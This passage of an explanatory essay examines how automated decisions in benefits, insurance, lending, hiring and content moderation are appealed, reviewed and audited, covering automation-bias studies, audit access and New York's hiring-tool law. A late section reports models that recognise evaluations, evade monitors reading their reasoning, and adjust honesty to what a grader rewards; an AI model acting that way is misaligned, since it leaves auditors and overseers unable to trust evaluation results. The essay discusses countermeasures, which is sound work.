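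The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in July 2023. They argued that the procedure irrationally and unfairly denied the grant to millions of people entitled to it. The High Court agreed in January 2025. It held that the online-only process affected the constitutional rights to equality and social security, and struck down several regulations, including those authorising the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

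A right to an explanation would have done little for these applicants. The reason "You received a deposit" is short, true and easy to understand, but someone who had borrowed the money would still have been refused. Applicants needed either a way to prove what the deposit was or an end to the test. The constitutional challenge was to the test, so it could help people who had never appealed.

### How many people appeal and win

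In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had the right to ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to PPC Land. There is some evidence from health insurance and social media about what happens when people do appeal.

In the United States, many older and disabled people get their public health insurance through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require approval before treatment. According to the health policy organisation KFF, insurers handled almost 50 million approval requests in 2023 and fully or partly denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials (roughly 374,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those (roughly 306,000).

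The figures don't show how many denials involved software. Federal rules require a physician or other qualified health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, so these denials should not be solely automated decisions, though a program may still have recommended them. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short care in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

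Social media platforms make many more decisions automatically. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automation to do it. Users can complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints by automated means alone. They can then go to an independent dispute body, though its rulings don't bind the platform. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Those cases include both automated and human removals, so the 52% figure can't show which kind is wrong more often.

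### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The reversal rate on appeal covers only the denials that patients appealed, so a rate of 82% does not show that Medicare Advantage insurers are wrong about 82% of all their denials. The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and treated this as evidence that the algorithm was wrong that often. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for less than 0.2% of all denials, and the reversal rate cannot establish how many of the rest were wrong.

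Suppose that a is the share of denials that people appeal, w is the share of appeals they win, and u is the share of the other denials that would have been reversed if someone had appealed. The share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is then

a × w + (1 − a) × u

For Medicare Advantage in 2023, this is 0.117 × 0.817 + 0.883 × u, or about 0.096 + 0.883 × u. Nobody knows u. If it is 0, 9.6% of denials would be overturned; if it is 0.1, about 18% would be; and if it is 1, 97.9% would be.

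We might expect u to be lower than the 81.7% among people who did appeal, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or pay for the treatment themselves. These effects probably vary between insurers and types of treatment, so one system's reversal rate can't be used to correct another's.

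A decision reversed on appeal may still have been right on the information available at the time. The doctor may have left out a test result and then sent it with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because fighting the appeal would cost more than the treatment. But a reviewer who trusts the machine too much will uphold some bad denials. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about wrongful approvals.

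The bank could estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 30,000 applications in a year, 600 applicants appeal and 480 win, a reversal rate of 80%. It then reviews 400 of the other refusals as carefully as it reviewed the appeals, asking those applicants for the same evidence, and finds that it should reverse 40 of them, or 10%. If the same rate holds for all 29,400 refusals without an appeal, about 2,940 of them were wrong. Adding the 480 successful appeals gives about 3,420 wrongful refusals, or 11.4% of all refusals. This error rate is far below the 80% reversal rate, but about six in seven people who were wrongly refused never appealed.

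## Independent review of cases and systems

The error rate in that last example depends on who re-examines the 400 refusals. A loan officer who helped choose the model has a reason to find few mistakes in its decisions. A reviewer who sees the bank's figure of 900 euros but not the applicant's bank statement can't find the mistake.

A reviewer's independence has three parts:

- appointment: who chooses the reviewer, pays them and can dismiss them
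- access: which files, data and people they can see without the bank's permission
- effect: whether the bank has to act on the finding, or at least publish it

A reviewer may have some of these without the others. A consultant may have full access to a bank's computers but still depend on the bank for next year's contract. An outside academic doesn't need the bank's money but can see only what it publishes. The EU's dispute bodies for social media are separate from the platforms, but their rulings aren't binding.

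A person can review one decision, or an auditor can examine the whole system. Reviewing one file can reveal the 900-euro mistake, but not a small bias like the one involving religion.

### A person who checks the machine

People review machine decisions in the hope that the two make different mistakes. Suppose the bank's model gets 15% of decisions wrong, and a loan officer who checks every decision overlooks 30% of the errors. Only 4.5% of decisions would still be wrong, provided the officer never overturns a correct one. The officer can also consider facts the model isn't given, such as a car loan that ends next month.

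Many governments have relied on human oversight of algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Some restrict only decisions made solely by machine. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the output. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the system and weighs all the relevant facts. None of them defined "meaningful", though the ICO's draft criteria have since begun to do so.

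Green objects that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. In most of the studies available at the time, people were bad at telling good outputs from bad ones, so they kept wrong recommendations and overturned right ones. If so, a rule that requires oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame from the managers who bought it to the clerk who signed off on the decision.

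In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS because they keep the final say, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the scores. But as Green points out, scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others read that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

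If every teacher had let the harsh mark of 5 stand, the average distance from the fair mark would have been 3 points. It was 1.39 points when the mark was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 when it was attributed to AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. This is more than the simple difference of 0.20, presumably because of their statistical adjustments. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

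The task was easy because the teachers had a list of which answers were correct and only had to count them. The harsh error corresponds to turning away a good customer, so it is the one that should worry a refused applicant. Most of the gap appeared whichever label the teachers saw. They stayed too close to any mark already given, so a reviewer should probably form their own view of a file before seeing the score.

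Wrong advice can do more damage when the task is hard. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters chose the error rate, so these figures show how much a trusted system's wrong suggestions can reduce accuracy, not how often this happens in hospitals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

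By contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, but extra information about the patient did.

US judges also often ignore risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, finds no evidence that they rely too much on such tools, and cites a study in which the scores' influence shrank over time. But an override can be worse than the score. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

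#### The child protection trial

The strongest evidence in favour of human involvement comes from a US county's child protection service. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

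Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families overall and did not simply send more investigators to those with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score led the teams to pay more attention to things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, but the trial didn't test this directly because the score alone didn't decide any case.

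The setting was unusually favourable because about five people discussed each case, knew things the algorithm didn't, and made the decision themselves instead of checking one a machine had already made. The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the tool, so the evaluators were not fully independent of it. They registered their plan in advance and measured harm with hospital records, which limits how much their connection to the tool could have affected the result.

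Risk scores may matter less elsewhere. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

#### When a reviewer makes things worse

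Suppose a share e of the bank's refusals is wrong. A reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong refusals and a share f of the right ones. The review reduces the number of mistakes only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the earlier example, 3,420 of 30,000 refusals were wrong. A reviewer who reverses half of them corrects 1,710 mistakes. But if the reviewer also overturns more than 6.4% of the 26,580 correct refusals, the bank ends up with more mistakes than before. The bank counts a bad loan as 1.5 times as costly as a lost customer, which lowers the limit to about 4.3%.

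The reviewer may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

A bank can estimate c and f by slipping test files into the reviewer's pile, some with a planted mistake, such as a debt counted twice, and some that it has checked thoroughly. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that public agencies test their procedures for challenging decisions on realistic cases before a system goes into use.

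### Who takes the blame for an override

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suspected that officials accept a machine's output because they will be blamed personally if they override it and things go wrong. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on a total of 2,808 US adults, German adults and German doctors.

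Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. These are the averages for US adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the doctor gave | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI |
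|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, participants rated the same treatment about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The German results were less consistent. The difference was statistically significant among doctors only for the non-standard dose, and among other adults only for the standard one.

Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasise that when the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought less of a doctor who rejected the advice, but when it recommended the non-standard dose, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally. A professional who overrides unusual advice to follow normal practice therefore seems fairly safe. A loan officer would have the same protection if the bank wrote down when officers should depart from the score.

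The effect may not extend to courts. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments about judges on three representative US samples and found no support for the blame effects they expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm.

Even if loan officers aren't blamed unfairly for disagreeing with the machine, they have another reason not to override its refusals. The bank finds out when an officer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, but it almost never finds out when an officer confirms a refusal that was wrong. An officer who wants a clean record therefore has an incentive to confirm nearly every refusal. The bank can counter this by having someone else review a sample of confirmed refusals and counting the mistakes against the officer.

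### What the law expects of the person who signs

The duty to inquire from the Tameside case is one check on officials who sign whatever the machine recommends. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and whether he had informed himself. Huq applies both tests to officials who rely on AI.

An officer who relies on an automated system can easily end up answering the wrong question. If the law grants a benefit to people whose income is below a limit, an officer who checks only whether a claimant's fraud score is high has not established whether the claimant qualifies. The Dutch officials who could not see what information their system had used would also have found it hard to show that they had enough information to decide.

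In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court applied the lenient standard described earlier and held that an authority doesn't breach the duty just because further inquiries would have been sensible. But in 2019 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. A court could therefore expect more from an official who judges whether someone is "suitable" than from one who checks an age.

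The EU's AI Act places part of the responsibility on the system's provider. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output correctly and overriding it when necessary. The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such outputs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into practical questions for employers, such as whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined cases and whether their corrections lead to system updates.

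Making reviewers aware that they may over-rely on AI is a weak remedy. Green cites evidence that over-reliance persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. It's also hard to prove that a particular reviewer deferred too much, since someone would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this is especially difficult in discrimination cases, because EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics. The provider's measure of fairness therefore doesn't settle whether the reviewer should have intervened.

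Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. They could use it only after public review and approval. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills is the sort of evidence this would require. They describe it as the first comprehensive field experiment of its kind in social policy, so many agencies would have to wait or run their own trials.

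### What an auditor can find

An audit can reveal faults that no review of a single file would expose, but how many depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do when they may only query a system, when they may inspect the model itself, and when they may also see the data and documents behind it. Applied to a bank, the comparison looks like this:

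| Access | What the auditor does | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries ("black box") | Submits applications and reads the answers | Two applications that differ only in religion get different answers |
| The model ("white box") | Traces its calculations, searches for inputs that make it fail, trains copies further | The model responds to a rare phrase that ordinary tests don't contain |
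| Data and documents ("outside the box") | Reads training data, code, emails and earlier test results | The past loans include debts counted twice, or a manager asked for a higher threshold without giving a reason |

Querying a large model can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may tell users what suits their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can look for examples of this, while one who can see its activations can test whether they contain information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model is much less likely to be tailoring its answers in this way.

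Methods for reading a model's activations are still imperfect, and even full access can't rule out the most sophisticated backdoors. Reviewers looking for corruption, such as the manager's change to the threshold, may learn more from the documents than from the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit. They work on every kind of model, give evidence about the actual system, and carry less risk of exposing trade secrets. The paper says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor is querying the same system that decides about applicants.

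Companies often cite trade secrets to refuse deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test the model remotely without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room on the company's premises. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts that forbid them to disclose what they learn. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, which are harder to inspect safely than a credit model.

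Auditors face other obstacles besides access. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) mentions disagreements about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness fits a case. Auditors also find it hard to learn from each other's work because organisations don't always have to publish audit reports.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

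The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.84. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum.

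A good ratio is little evidence that a tool chooses candidates on merit or honestly. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1. So could a tool whose vendor sells places on the shortlist, as long as it sells them to men and women, and to each racial group, at similar rates.

#### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

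An employer without a published audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion, so two employers could use the same tool and only one need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

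Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results had a good reason not to publish them, because someone could use the report to sue for discrimination. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

The city didn't do much to find violations either. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 after examining its first two years. The responsible department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls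 to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

Public agencies' own systems have similar gaps. In August, City & State (2026) reported on the comptroller's follow-up to a separate audit of how New York City governs its use of AI. The follow-up found that the city had made progress but still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

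#### How independent the auditors are

The law is strictest about conflicts of interest. As *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains, it bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in an organisation that did. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds many problems may get fewer customers.

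The law is weaker on what auditors can access and what effect their findings have. Most employers rent their tools from vendors. Employers and their auditors usually can't see the training data or code, and the law doesn't require vendors to provide them. The audit's finding also isn't binding, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

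### Showing one system and running another

An independent auditor with full access can still examine the wrong system. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows which tests to expect can adjust its model's answers to them. A company can also show the auditor a fair model and use a different one for real applicants. New York's published ratios would not reveal such a switch unless they were calculated from real decisions.

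Recent proposals make it harder for a bank to pass an audit with one model and decide applications with another. Stewart's surprise tests would help if regulators submitted them through the ordinary application form, so that the bank couldn't tell them from real applications. A published commitment, combined with a proof or a signed statement from the chip running the model, can tie the audited model to the one that makes the decisions.

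An auditor can also do a simpler check, which is to rerun past decisions from the log on the model the bank presented. Suppose the bank secretly uses a different model for real applicants, and the two disagree on 2% of cases. The chance that 200 randomly chosen decisions all match is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the auditor would almost certainly find a mismatch.

Detecting rarer cheating requires a larger sample. If someone bypassed the model to sell 50 approvals among 100,000 decisions, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. With a model as small as the loan formula, the auditor can rerun all 100,000 decisions. A language model is more expensive to run, and a mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating because the model can give different answers to the same input.

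These checks fail if the bank falsifies the log, so the auditor should choose some applicants and compare the log with the decision letters they received. The auditor should also verify some of the inputs, since rerunning the model can't show that an input is false.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently during an audit even if nobody at the company wants it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, the safety report published with the model. The card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

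Højmark and colleagues found that a version of o3 became more or less honest depending on what it had learned its grader rewarded. A model that mistakes an auditor for a grader could therefore treat the audit's test cases more fairly than real ones, although recognising a test doesn't by itself mean that a model behaves better.

Typical audit questions are easy for a model to recognise because few real applicants submit 50 copies of the same loan application with one word changed in each. An auditor can make tests less obvious by using real past applications and mixing them with the bank's daily traffic. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also look for signs that the model has recognised a test.

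### Government evaluators inside companies

Some US lawmakers want the government to do some of this review itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and, like two rival proposals, let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law in early December 2026, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

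These evaluators would formally be more independent than New York's auditors. The company would not choose or pay them, they would work where the models are built, and their findings could lead to a ban. They could still lose some independence if they hoped to work for the company later. Financial auditing has faced the same problem, so US law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest.

A government can have its own stake in the result, for example when it uses the model to decide about benefits or to investigate its opponents. Evaluators who answer to a minister are then not independent of the decision maker. The draft is also aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models, so it would not address a bank that feeds the wrong debt figure into a two-line formula.
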